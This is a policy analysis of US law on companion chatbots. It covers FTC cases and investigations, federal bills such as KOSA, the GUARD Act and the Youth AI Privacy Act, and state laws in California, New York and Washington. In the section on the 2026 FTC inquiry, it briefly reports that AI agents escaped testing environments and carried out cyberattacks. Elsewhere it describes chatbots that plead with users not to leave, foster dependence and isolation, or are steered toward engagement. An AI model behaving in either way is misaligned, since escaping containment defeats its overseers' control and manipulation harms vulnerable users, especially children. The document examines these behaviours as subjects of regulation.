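### What the FTC has done about chatbots

The FTC's closest case to one about exploitative messages was against NGL, an app that let teenagers receive anonymous questions from friends, and it did not involve a chatbot. According to the FTC, NGL generated some of the messages itself, including one along the lines of "I know what you did", then charged up to $9.99 a week for a subscription that supposedly revealed the sender. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $5 million and stop offering anonymous messaging to under-18s. The case worked because the messages were fake and NGL used them to sell subscriptions. A companion chatbot's message that it misses a user may be harder to call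 fake, and the chatbot may never mention money.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Department of Justice. The UK's data protection regulator had already investigated the chatbot over its risk assessment. The FTC said it had reason to believe that My AI posed risks and harms to young users, but it did not publish the complaint, so the legal theory is unknown. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, objected that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. He became chairman days later, and no public lawsuit appears to have followed.

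That September, under Ferguson, the FTC ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for negative effects on children and teenagers, design and approve characters, and make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. Such studies are slow; the FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have published a report on the chatbots or brought a case based on the answers.

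Outside groups have asked the FTC to go further. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes a 67-page complaint that three organisations filed in January 2025 against Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika. They alleged fake testimonials, deceptive marketing, and manipulative offers of paid features that took advantage of users' vulnerabilities. Anyone can file such a complaint, and the FTC does not have to act on it. The testimonial allegation easily fits the test for deception. To act on the allegation about vulnerabilities, the FTC would have to argue that the offers were unfair, on grounds it has not yet put to a court in a case about an AI companion.

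### What the 2026 investigation concerns

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed a newer and much more public inquiry on a different subject. It was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The inquiry began that summer. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that AI agents escaped from testing environments and carried out cyberattacks.

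Two weeks later the FTC sent each of them a civil subpoena more than 50 pages long. It demanded documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received demands (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

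The agency is investigating whether the companies acted unfairly or deceptively, but it has not publicly identified the conduct it suspects. None of this reporting connects the inquiry to companion chatbots, children or emotional manipulation. The demand for marketing material could still lead to an ordinary deception case if a company overstated the safety of its products. On the same day as the subpoenas, state attorneys general filed a lawsuit against OpenAI that is more relevant to this subject, alleging under consumer protection laws that the company misled users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was.

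### The proposed statement on altered outputs

In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a new way to apply the deception test to AI. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the agency to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC argues in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that consumers expect accurate answers, and that a company may deceive them if it steers a system towards other goals without telling them. This would hold even if the company was trying to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The FTC adds in its announcement of the proposal (2026) that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict.

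Companies could avoid the problem by disclosing the other objectives, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that the disclosure would have to be repeated, clear and conspicuous. The proposed policy statement would not bind courts, and BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

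The FTC is concerned here with ideology, but its reasoning would also apply to chatbots designed to maximise engagement, though the agency has not drawn this conclusion. A company that sells a chatbot as a caring friend while training it to keep people talking for as long as possible is also steering its outputs towards a goal that users did not request and do not expect. If undisclosed steering towards a political goal is deceptive, undisclosed steering towards engagement would seem to be too.

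The proposal could also make some state chatbot laws harder to apply, though probably not most. Requiring a chatbot to remind users that it is a machine makes its output more accurate, but a rule against encouraging dependence is less straightforward because some users may want the affection that the rule removes.

### A "national nanny"?

Critics have accused the FTC of overreach before. In 1978 it proposed to restrict television advertising to children. One option would have banned all advertising to audiences with many children too young to understand its purpose. Another would have banned advertisements for the sugary foods most harmful to older children's teeth. The *Washington Post* wrote that the plan would turn the agency into "a great national nanny". Congress let the FTC's funding lapse briefly in 1980 and prohibited it from using unfairness as the basis for a rule in that proceeding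 or any substantially similar one. The agency abandoned the plan in 1981. Its staff still thought that advertising to young children was a legitimate concern, but could not find a workable remedy. The prohibition remains law, so the FTC may sue a company over an unfair advertisement to children but may not write a general rule on that basis.

In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller criticizes the FTC's proposed statement on AI. He argues that the agency has not identified a single deceived consumer, and that what it calls steering is editing, which the First Amendment protects. He recalls that in 2004 the FTC refused to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to evaluate the news itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a similar objection in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous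 AI Policy Proposal*, where Noble and Tsukayama (2026) say that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns against moral panic and prefers targeted safeguards against documented harms.

The argument for a flexible standard dates from the FTC's creation in 1914, when Congress decided that listing unfair practices would be an "endless task" because businesses would invent new ones as fast as legislators could ban the old. The 1978 plan was also a rule for an entire industry, whereas in a case against one company, the FTC has to prove a particular injury and the company can contest the claim in court, as Amazon did.

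An agency can also underuse a flexible power. In a 2003 FTC speech on the history of the agency's power to act against unfair practices, the speaker accepted that the agency had misused this power in the 1970s, but added that it almost entirely avoided using it in the 1990s.

The objection that the FTC is acting as a nanny is weak in the dark pattern cases, because nobody has a legitimate interest in charging people for things they did not agree to buy. It is much stronger when the FTC judges what a chatbot says. Ferguson opposed the My AI complaint on free speech grounds, and eighteen months later led the FTC in proposing a theory that draws the same objection. If the meaning of "deceptive" depends that much on who runs the agency, even a careful company cannot easily plan for it. Bills before Congress would give the FTC more specific duties over chatbots, which might make enforcement more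 predictable.

### Can lost time or emotional dependence be a substantial injury?

In its 1980 statement, the FTC says that substantial injury usually means lost money, and sometimes a risk to health or safety. Emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". The agency was reassuring advertisers that it would not ban an advertisement because some viewers found it tasteless, which is a very different case from a teenager who cannot stop talking to an AI companion. It also made an exception for extreme cases with clearly demonstrated tangible injury, which it compared to the harassing late-night calls that debt collectors are forbidden to make.

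Courts have counted lost time as an injury, but in a different setting. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit considered a website that fraudsters had used to draw cheques on other people's accounts, and it counted the time and trouble victims spent getting their money back as part of the injury. Many people enjoy the time they spend with a chatbot, so the FTC would need some way to tell wasted hours from pleasant ones. It would probably do better to argue from harm to health, because a doctor can describe the injury to a child who sleeps too little for months. The agency could also add up smaller losses across millions of users.

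Emotional dependence most easily meets the test when it leads to something tangible, such as self-harm, abandoned medical treatment or ruinous spending. The Epic settlement suggests that the FTC is willing to treat psychological harm to minors as substantial. But dependence in someone who is otherwise well probably does not meet the test as the agency has explained it.

State laws against emotional dependence cannot fill this gap on their own. The statute lets the FTC use established public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the primary basis for that finding, according to an outline of advertising law by Lesley Fair, a lawyer at the agency. Some scholars would read the injury test more broadly. Herrine, for example, proposes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* to reinterpret it around freedom from domination.

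A company would also argue that users can avoid the injury by closing the app. The FTC could reply with a case it cited in 1980, in which salesmen at Arthur Murray, a chain of dance studios, put emotional pressure on customers and would not let them leave the room until they signed a contract. A chatbot that pleads with a user who says goodbye also puts emotional pressure on her as she tries to leave, though it cannot physically stop her. For most adults, that difference might decide the case, but it matters less for a nine-year-old who believes that the chatbot will cry.

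The FTC must also weigh the benefits of companion chatbots, which comfort many users, and the burdens of a remedy, including any loss of innovation. It would probably struggle to show that companions as a whole do more harm than good. It could instead challenge one feature, such as a chatbot's pleading with users, which does little for them and could be removed with little loss. The FTC took this approach in its dark pattern cases. In the Fortnite case, it objected to the layout of the buttons, so it didn't have to weigh the enjoyment of the game against its harms. With a chatbot, the agency would still need evidence that the pleading caused the injury.

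## What do US child safety bills and chatbot laws say about manipulation?

Few US child safety bills and chatbot laws define manipulation; most specify a product, an age limit and a list of harms or features. A Washington State law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 forbids chatbots from pleading with minors, so a regulator does not have to prove that the pleading hurt anyone. Other US lawmakers want to keep minors away from AI companions altogether, or to make companies take reasonable care and let courts decide what that involves.

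### The Kids Online Safety Act and its House rival

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is the oldest of the federal bills, and senators wrote it with social media in mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), a briefing from Congress's own nonpartisan staff, compares the Senate's current version with the one the House has passed. In the Senate version, platforms must take reasonable care, whenever they create or introduce a design feature, to prevent or reduce these harms to minors:

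- severe threats of physical violence;
- sexual exploitation and abuse;
- the sale or use of drugs, tobacco, alcohol or gambling;
- financial harm caused by deceptive practices;
- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour;
- depression and anxiety that a clinician could diagnose from verifiable symptoms and that relate to compulsive usage;
- patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage.

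Compulsive usage is the part of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) that matters most for exploitation. The version introduced in 2025 defined it as persistent, repetitive use that significantly affects a major part of life, such as sleeping, eating or learning. A regulator could look for such patterns in a company's usage data without having to find a child with a diagnosis. The bill also named design features such as infinite scrolling, push notifications and rewards for time spent.

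*US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the House left the duty of care out of its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which passed by 267 votes to 117. Under that bill, platforms would need only "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against the first four harms on the list, none of which is psychological. They would still have to offer minors safeguards that limit features encouraging compulsive usage, and undergo an annual independent audit. The House bill protects people under 17, as KOSA did when introduced, and the FTC and state attorneys general would enforce either bill.

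Neither bill fits a standalone companion app well. The House definition of a platform requires, among other things, that users can search for and follow one another and that the service exists mainly for sharing what users create. An app in which a child talks only to a chatbot meets neither requirement. KOSA also covers video games, messaging applications and streaming services, but a companion app's provider would argue that a messaging application carries messages between people. The House package deals with chatbots separately. A draft from the U.S. House (2026), dated a week before the vote, defines a chatbot as any AI system marketed to consumers that converses with them in natural language, whether or not it behaves like a friend.

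### The GUARD Act

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *GUARD Act* (2025) takes the most direct approach. Under the Senate Judiciary Committee's 2026 rewrite, nobody under 18 could use an AI companion. The bill's findings describe companions as able to influence behaviour "in ways that exploit the developmental vulnerabilities of minors". That phrase is as close as any federal bill comes to the language of the EU AI Act, but it has no legal force of its own, and a court applying the ban would not consider whether a particular companion exploited anyone.

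Everything therefore depends on the definition of an AI companion. The chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction with the user, and it must also do at least one of the following:

- keep giving responses that suggest affection or attachment to the user;
- engage in interactions in which the user makes emotional disclosures;
- present a lasting persona and hold itself out as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

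The second of these depends partly on what the user does. A sixteen-year-old might open a general-purpose assistant to revise for a chemistry test, then describe a break-up. If the assistant answers with warmth, it may be simulating an emotional interaction that involves her disclosures, and so legally become a companion partway through the conversation. Its provider could respond by verifying every user's age or by training the assistant to be emotionally distant with people who are upset, though the sponsors seem to have intended neither.

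Companies would have to freeze every existing companion account on the day the law took effect and reopen each one only after the user proved they were an adult, for which typing in a birth date would not be enough. Every chatbot would have to tell users of any age at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and no chatbot could pose as a licensed professional.

The bill would also create two criminal offences, each with a fine of up to $250,000. One concerns sexually explicit conduct with minors. The other applies to anyone who offers a chatbot to the public knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to commit suicide, self-harm or serious violence. Breaches of the age and disclosure rules would carry civil penalties up to the same maximum. The US Attorney General would pursue these penalties in court, and state attorneys general could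 seek injunctions.

The committee narrowed the bill but raised its maximum fines. The 2025 version required an account and an age check for both general-purpose chatbots and companions, required a reminder every thirty minutes, and set fines of up to $100,000. The 2026 version limits the age checks to companions and drops the half-hourly reminder. The committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, with parents whose children had died or harmed themselves in attendance, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that a bipartisan companion bill was introduced in the House.

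### Bills that would regulate the chatbot instead

The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), sponsored by Ed Markey, would let minors keep their chatbots but remove certain features. In the text that Markey brought to the Commerce Committee, a company that knows a user is under 18 may not include:

- rewards or badges based on how often or how long the user chats;
- notifications, apart from the reminder that the chatbot is an AI;
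- messages that the user did not prompt, or "any form of solicitation of engagement";
- signs that imitate a person at the other end, such as typing bubbles or an "online" indicator.

Most items on this list are as easy to check as a dark pattern on a booking site, but solicitation of engagement is harder. It would presumably cover a chatbot that begs a child not to log off, but it might also cover a math tutor that ends an explanation by asking whether the child would like to try another problem. The list doesn't mention flattery or expressions of jealousy, so a chatbot could use both if it waited for the child to write first.

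The memory rule in Markey's bill is more precise than the one in the proposed EU KIDS Act, which does not settle when one interaction ends and the next begins. A session ends twelve hours after the minor's last message or three days after it began, whichever is sooner, and the chatbot cannot extend it by writing first. Only personal data from the current session may influence the chatbot's replies, although a parent could lengthen a session to up to thirty days. In committee, Ted Cruz argued that parents should be able to choose a longer period because memory helps with activities such as learning a language. Maria Cantwell replied that unlimited memory was a risk to children (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

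Unlike the European proposal, this rule has no exception for safety. Another part of the text lets companies process what a minor types in order to address identified risks of harm. So a company could apparently record that a girl mentioned suicide on Monday and have staff follow up, but could not use that record to make the chatbot more careful with her on Friday. This looks like an oversight that a single clause would correct.

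Markey's text also bans profiling minors and advertising to them through chatbots. It bans training models on their data too, with exceptions for safety work. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it. The committee removed a provision that would have let parents sue, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

Cruz and Brian Schatz would instead let parents decide how much attachment to a chatbot is too much. Their CHATBOT Act would require "family accounts" that let parents oversee their children's use, and teenagers would need parental consent to open an account, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The strongest safety settings would apply by default, and parents could limit the time their children spend and switch off notifications and rewards. The company would have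 to tell parents if a child on a family account appeared suicidal.

Two further bills come closer to defining manipulation by what a chatbot says. The SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, would stop chatbots from mimicking emotions to isolate children or make them unhealthily dependent (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would prohibit chatbots from interacting romantically with children or encouraging self-harm (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

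A bill from Tammy Duckworth would commission a study of the physical, mental, emotional and social risks of AI toys, and have the FTC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission draw up a plan. Duckworth told the committee that current toy rules mainly address physical hazards.

### Where the bills stand after the midterms

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, the committee sent KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act, the CHATBOT Act and the toy bill to the full Senate by voice vote on 5 August. The GUARD Act had been before the full Senate since May. The KIDS Act had passed the House but not the Senate.

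Any bill not enacted before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both houses in November, so Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. The chatbot bills have sponsors in both parties, who could reintroduce them within days. The disagreement over the duty of care may continue under the new majority, because the House text that omits the duty came from a bipartisan agreement. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reports that the revisions were meant to address Democrats' concerns about privacy and state laws.

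### What counts as a companion in state law

Meanwhile, states have passed their own laws. New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users that the chatbot is not a person. New York requires this reminder for every user, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours. California requires a reminder every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break, only for users the company knows are minors. California also requires measures to keep sexually explicit material away from these minors.

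These laws and the federal bills draw the boundary around the product in different places.

| Law or bill | What it covers | What it lets out |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Chatbots with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions | Bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help; game characters that can talk only about the game; smart speakers that sustain no relationship |
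| New York | Systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a personal dialogue | Customer service bots; internal business tools; products mainly designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help |
| GUARD Act | Chatbots that simulate a relationship or emotional interaction and show affection, receive emotional disclosures or have a persona | Bots confined to a narrow purpose that cannot discuss anything else |
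| Youth AI Privacy Act | Any adaptive chatbot that simulates interpersonal interaction | No listed product |

California's SB 243 probably covers general-purpose assistants, because its test is what a chatbot is capable of and many people find company in an assistant. In New York, the provider could argue that the law doesn't cover a product designed and marketed for getting work done, even if a lonely user talks to it every night. New York also requires all three behaviours together, so a companion that discussed feelings only after the user raised them would fall outside the law, however attached the user became.

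A video game pirate that can discuss only treasure and cannons is exempt in California and under the GUARD Act. If the studio connects the pirate to a language model that will chat about anything, the GUARD Act would bar children from talking to it, because it is a fictional character with a lasting persona and may well simulate a friendship.

Neither New York nor California defines manipulation. In either state, a companion chatbot may tell an adult that it will be heartbroken if she leaves, as long as it gives the required reminders that it is not human. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, an injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

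### Washington's list of techniques

Washington's legislature passed HB 2225 in 2026. For minors, companies must take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with the chatbot. The statute lists examples:

- prompting the user to come back for emotional support or company;
- excessive praise meant to create attachment or prolong use;
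- imitating a romantic partner;
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to stop, cut down or delete the account;
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot;
- encouraging the minor to keep things from parents or other trusted adults;
- discouraging breaks;
- asking for gifts or purchases as the price of keeping the relationship going.

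This is the fullest definition of chatbot manipulation in any of the American texts discussed here. A tester can check a transcript for nearly every item on the list, which addresses a complaint about the EU KIDS Act, that nobody can tell when comfort becomes dependence. The list describes what a message does rather than its wording, so a company could not evade it by replacing "I missed you" with a synonym. Nobody has to show that a child was harmed. The state's attorney general and private plaintiffs can both enforce the law through Washington's consumer protection statute.

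Some of the wording is still vague. "Excessive" praise needs a standard of comparison, as does "excessive" use in the European proposal. Several items depend on what an output is designed to do, and a company could argue that nobody designed a behavior its model learned in training. The duty to take reasonable measures weakens that argument, since a company that reads its own transcripts will eventually notice the behavior. Adults get only a notice that they are talking to a machine, so the widower and the woman of forty are no better protected than in New York.

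### Three strategies

American lawmakers are pursuing three strategies, though several of the bills and laws combine them. The first is to restrict access by age. The GUARD Act bans access below a set age, while the milder CHATBOT Act lets a parent allow it. The second is to ban specific techniques, as Washington State, the Youth AI Privacy Act and the SAFE KIDS Act do. The New York and California laws are closest to this strategy because they also give specific instructions, though most of those concern notices and crises. The third is to impose a duty of care, as KOSA does. In September, Senate negotiators were also considering a duty of care for AI companies generally, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

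An age ban addresses gradual harms that most other laws fail to prevent. If a thirteen-year-old never gets a companion chatbot, nobody has to determine when she became dependent on it. But the ban also keeps minors from companions that do no harm, depends entirely on the age check, and stops protecting users when they turn eighteen. Such a law would give companies no reason to make companions less manipulative, because it would not regulate what companions tell adults, who would be the only lawful users.

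Banning specific techniques lets companies keep offering the product and gives them clear instructions. It works best for conduct visible in a single message or a settings page, and less well for a chatbot that says nothing objectionable but is always available, kind and in agreement with the user. Such a chatbot may create more dependence than one that pleads clumsily. A list of banned techniques also becomes outdated. Washington's covers what researchers and parents had noticed by early 2026, and a model trained to keep people talking may learn other techniques.

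A duty of care, by contrast, would cover techniques that nobody has named yet, and companies would have to look for problems instead of waiting for a legislature to describe them. But careful companies would be less certain what to do, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling on California's design code shows how American courts may treat broad terms such as "materially detrimental". To reduce this risk, KOSA lists harms and requires verifiable symptoms for some of them. As a result, a teenager's loneliness or neglected friendships do not count unless they appear as a disorder or a pattern of compulsive use.

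For companion chatbots, a list of manipulative techniques combined with a duty to look for new ones would probably protect more children than any of the three strategies alone. No federal bill combines the two. Markey's bill lists techniques for chatbots but includes no such duty, and KOSA's duty hardly applies to chatbots.

### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

Liu reports that David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called KOSA "a dangerous assault on free speech". Inserra argues that the duty of care lets the government label lawful content as dangerous to minors and makes platforms suppress it. Senator Markey, a Democrat who supports other bills in the package, warns that officials could use the law against LGBTQ+ young people, and that the current FTC makes this more likely (Office of Senator Markey, *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*,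 2026).

Supporters answer that the bill regulates products. *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids' Online Safety Right* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), describes the whole package as requiring companies to build safer products. This argument works reasonably well for autoplay and push notifications, which express no opinion. It is harder to make for a chatbot, where the design and the words are nearly the same thing. For example, Washington's rule against a chatbot saying that it will be lonely directly restricts what the chatbot can say.

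The best-known ruling on whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output came from a wrongful death suit. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her fourteen-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself in 2024. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output as speech at that stage and let most of the claims proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died in April 2025, have brought a similar suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, and other families have also sued.

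These suits rest mainly on negligence and product liability, which don't require a statutory definition of manipulation. They are also brought after someone has died. Some of the rules may survive even if courts eventually decide that chatbot output is speech. Governments can regulate misleading commercial speech, which arguably includes a company's chatbot telling a paying child that it suffers when she is away. A ban on all companion chatbots for minors would be harder to defend, because it would also cover chatbots that don't manipulate, such as one that helps a shy boy practise conversation.

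### Teenagers with nobody else to talk to

Some teenagers use companion chatbots because the people around them are unkind or absent. An age ban takes the chatbots away from these teenagers too. A parental consent rule may be worse for a gay fifteen-year-old whose parents would throw him out if they knew, since he would have to ask them for permission. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* lists access to conversations among the controls parents would get. Companies would also have to close the accounts of minors who lack a family account or consent, and delete their data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) makes the broader objection stated in its title.

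Sponsors of the bans reply that isolated teenagers should not be relying on a product that can encourage self-harm. This argument carries weight in Congress because of the bereaved parents who have attended committee hearings. But these teenagers would not necessarily be safer without a chatbot. The CHATBOT Act at least requires companies to refer suicidal minors to crisis services. Its rule on notifying parents could be improved with an exception for cases where notice would put the child in danger. A ban on manipulative techniques would restrict teenagers the least, since they could still confide in a chatbot, but it would not be allowed to isolate them further.

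### One federal rule or fifty state ones

A company that offers a companion chatbot nationally has to comply with the laws of California, New York and, from January, Washington. Connecticut has also passed a law, SB 5. Companies complain of a patchwork, and the definitions in the table above do differ enough that the same product can count as a companion under California law and an office tool under New York law.

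The duties themselves conflict less than the complaint suggests. They would truly conflict only if one state prohibited what another required. Washington requires hourly reminders for minors and California requires one every three hours, so a company that reminds every minor hourly satisfies both. Companies can follow the strictest rule everywhere, although doing so costs money and may annoy users.

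Most of the child safety bills would not override stricter state laws. The GUARD Act and Markey's bill would preserve any state law that is at least as protective. The KIDS Act would override state laws that conflict with it, but the Congressional Research Service explains that states could still give minors greater protection and that contract, tort and product liability law would still apply. Lawsuits like Garcia's would therefore remain possible.

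Broader negotiations about AI threaten the state laws. In June 2026 the White House offered to support KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital replicas of real people, if Congress would block state AI laws. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes the offer and the objections of free speech groups. The Senate draft that surfaced in September would also override state AI laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 had asked for federal preemption but exempted state child safety laws. What happens to SB 243 and HB 2225 would depend on whether a final text repeats that exemption and how widely it defines child safety. New York's law would be especially exposed because it protects users of every age and is not obviously a child safety law.

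Users of AI companions would be worse off if Congress preempted state chatbot laws in exchange for passing KOSA, because KOSA's duty of care mostly applies to social media.

### Who shaped the drafts

Companies lobby on all of these bills, and several bills lost provisions that companies had reason to dislike. An earlier version of SB 243 would have made companies take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or otherwise encouraging more use. The legislature removed this provision, which was the part of the bill that dealt with exploitation, and some child safety groups, including Common Sense Media, withdrew their support. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill and, on the same day, vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom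 said it might amount to a total ban for minors. In Congress, the House dropped the duty of care and a Senate committee dropped the parents' right to sue.

None of this proves that companies wrote the amendments, and narrowing a bill can improve it. The first version of the GUARD Act would have required every adult to verify their age before using a general-purpose chatbot, even to ask for a recipe. Narrowing that requirement took little protection away from children. Removing the ban on unpredictable rewards from SB 243 is harder to defend on the same grounds, because an operator can drop such rewards without checking anyone's age or changing the chatbot's purpose.

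## Who counts as vulnerable, and what must a company know about its users?

Most American chatbot laws and bills single out minors as the vulnerable group. The EU AI Act has a closed list that covers age, disability, and a person's social or economic situation. Some legal scholars think such lists are the wrong approach online, because a system with detailed information about its users can find moments when almost any of them is easy to influence. On either view, a company can account only for vulnerabilities it knows about, and laws differ in how much they require it to find out.

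### Vulnerable groups and vulnerable moments

The case for protecting defined groups has three premises. The first is that some people are much less able than most to recognise or resist influence. The second is that outsiders can identify these people by a trait, such as age or a diagnosis. The third is that the law should treat everyone else as competent, partly out of respect and partly because businesses could hardly advertise if they had to treat every customer as a child.

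In *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) reject the second premise for digital markets. They argue that everyone is potentially vulnerable, because everyone has biases, needs and attachments that others can use, and that circumstances determine whether the vulnerability becomes actual. An app can record what each user does, test variations and adjust itself, so its operator can learn which weaknesses can be used on each person, and when. The longer someone uses the app, the more the operator knows about them and the more they trust the app. Helberger and colleagues conclude that digital markets produce much of the vulnerability found in them, which they call "digital vulnerability". They consider it unfair to use technology to make any consumer vulnerable.

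One example is Pokémon Go, a free game that sells incubators for hatching virtual eggs. Its developer, Niantic, can change which creatures hatch, watch how sales respond, and then announce a short event with popular creatures and a discount on incubators. This can work on players who are not young, ill or gullible.

A grieving adult is a hard case for the group view. Suppose a woman of 45 lost her husband in March, and a memorial app offers her an expensive upgrade on the morning of his birthday. She has no lasting trait that a legislature would list, and in two years she may need no protection. On Helberger and colleagues' account, the offer is wrong because the app knows the date and uses it. But an undertaker who steers her towards the most expensive coffin also takes advantage of her grief, and he knows only what he can see across the desk. Her situation makes her vulnerable in both cases,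 though technology lets a seller find thousands of people in that situation at once.

A capable 17-year-old is a hard case for both views. She runs a small online business and spots scams faster than her parents do. The group view protects her as a vulnerable user until she turns 18 and then stops. Its defenders can answer that a law for millions of people needs a simple line, and that protecting her unnecessarily does little harm if it only turns off her notifications by default. It does more harm if the law bars her from a product. Helberger and colleagues would look at what the system has learned about her, since she might be shrewd about money and still unable to ignore a chatbot that writes to her at midnight. Although an inspector can check her age in a minute, establishing this would take weeks of her data.

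A wealthy 50-year-old surgeon gambles online and can afford to lose €3,000 on a bad night. He understands the odds. His casino has learned that he bets most heavily after a loss, late on Thursdays, and sends him a free bet then. Under a group-based law, he would count as competent unless he had a gambling disorder that qualified as a disability. Under the digital view, the free bet seems wrong, but that judgment may be too quick, since a wine merchant also writes to customers when they usually buy. Helberger and colleagues borrow a definition under which people are vulnerable to the extent that they cannot prevent things that would undermine what matters to them. If the surgeon has set himself a weekly limit and the free bets arrive as he reaches it, the casino is working against a goal he chose. If he would still defend his Thursday betting when calm, it is much harder to say what the casino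 has taken from him besides money.

### If everyone is vulnerable, is anyone?

Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026), in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, accept that the boundary between average and vulnerable consumers is disappearing online, but they object to calling everyone vulnerable because that would make the legal category useless. (Apple, Snapchat and TikTok were among the companies that gave support or input to the project, but they bear no responsibility for the report.) The political theorist Alyson Cole makes the related argument that including everybody in the category makes it harder to see the people who most need help.

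Helberger and colleagues anticipate this objection, claiming that everyone is potentially vulnerable, but not to the same degree or in the same way. The reply works as philosophy, but a court would still need a way to tell when potential vulnerability has become actual. The blog Transformative Private Law reports that some scholars would avoid the problem by presuming that all consumers are vulnerable online. Every trader would then owe every customer the same special care, so a pensioner with dementia would get no more protection than the surgeon.

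The two views are easier to combine if each is used to justify different rules. Universal vulnerability is a good reason to ban certain conduct towards everyone, such as timing an offer to coincide with a bereavement, while group membership is a good reason for stricter defaults and a lower threshold of harm. Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, similarly requires member states to recognise that all consumers are structurally vulnerable, and separately to protect "hyper-vulnerable" consumers, whose age, health or circumstances make their position worse.

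### The average consumer and the vulnerable consumer

EU consumer law normally judges a commercial practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Ondrejová (2025) explains in *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC* that courts decide whether the practice would have influenced this hypothetical consumer, without counting how many people it actually influenced.

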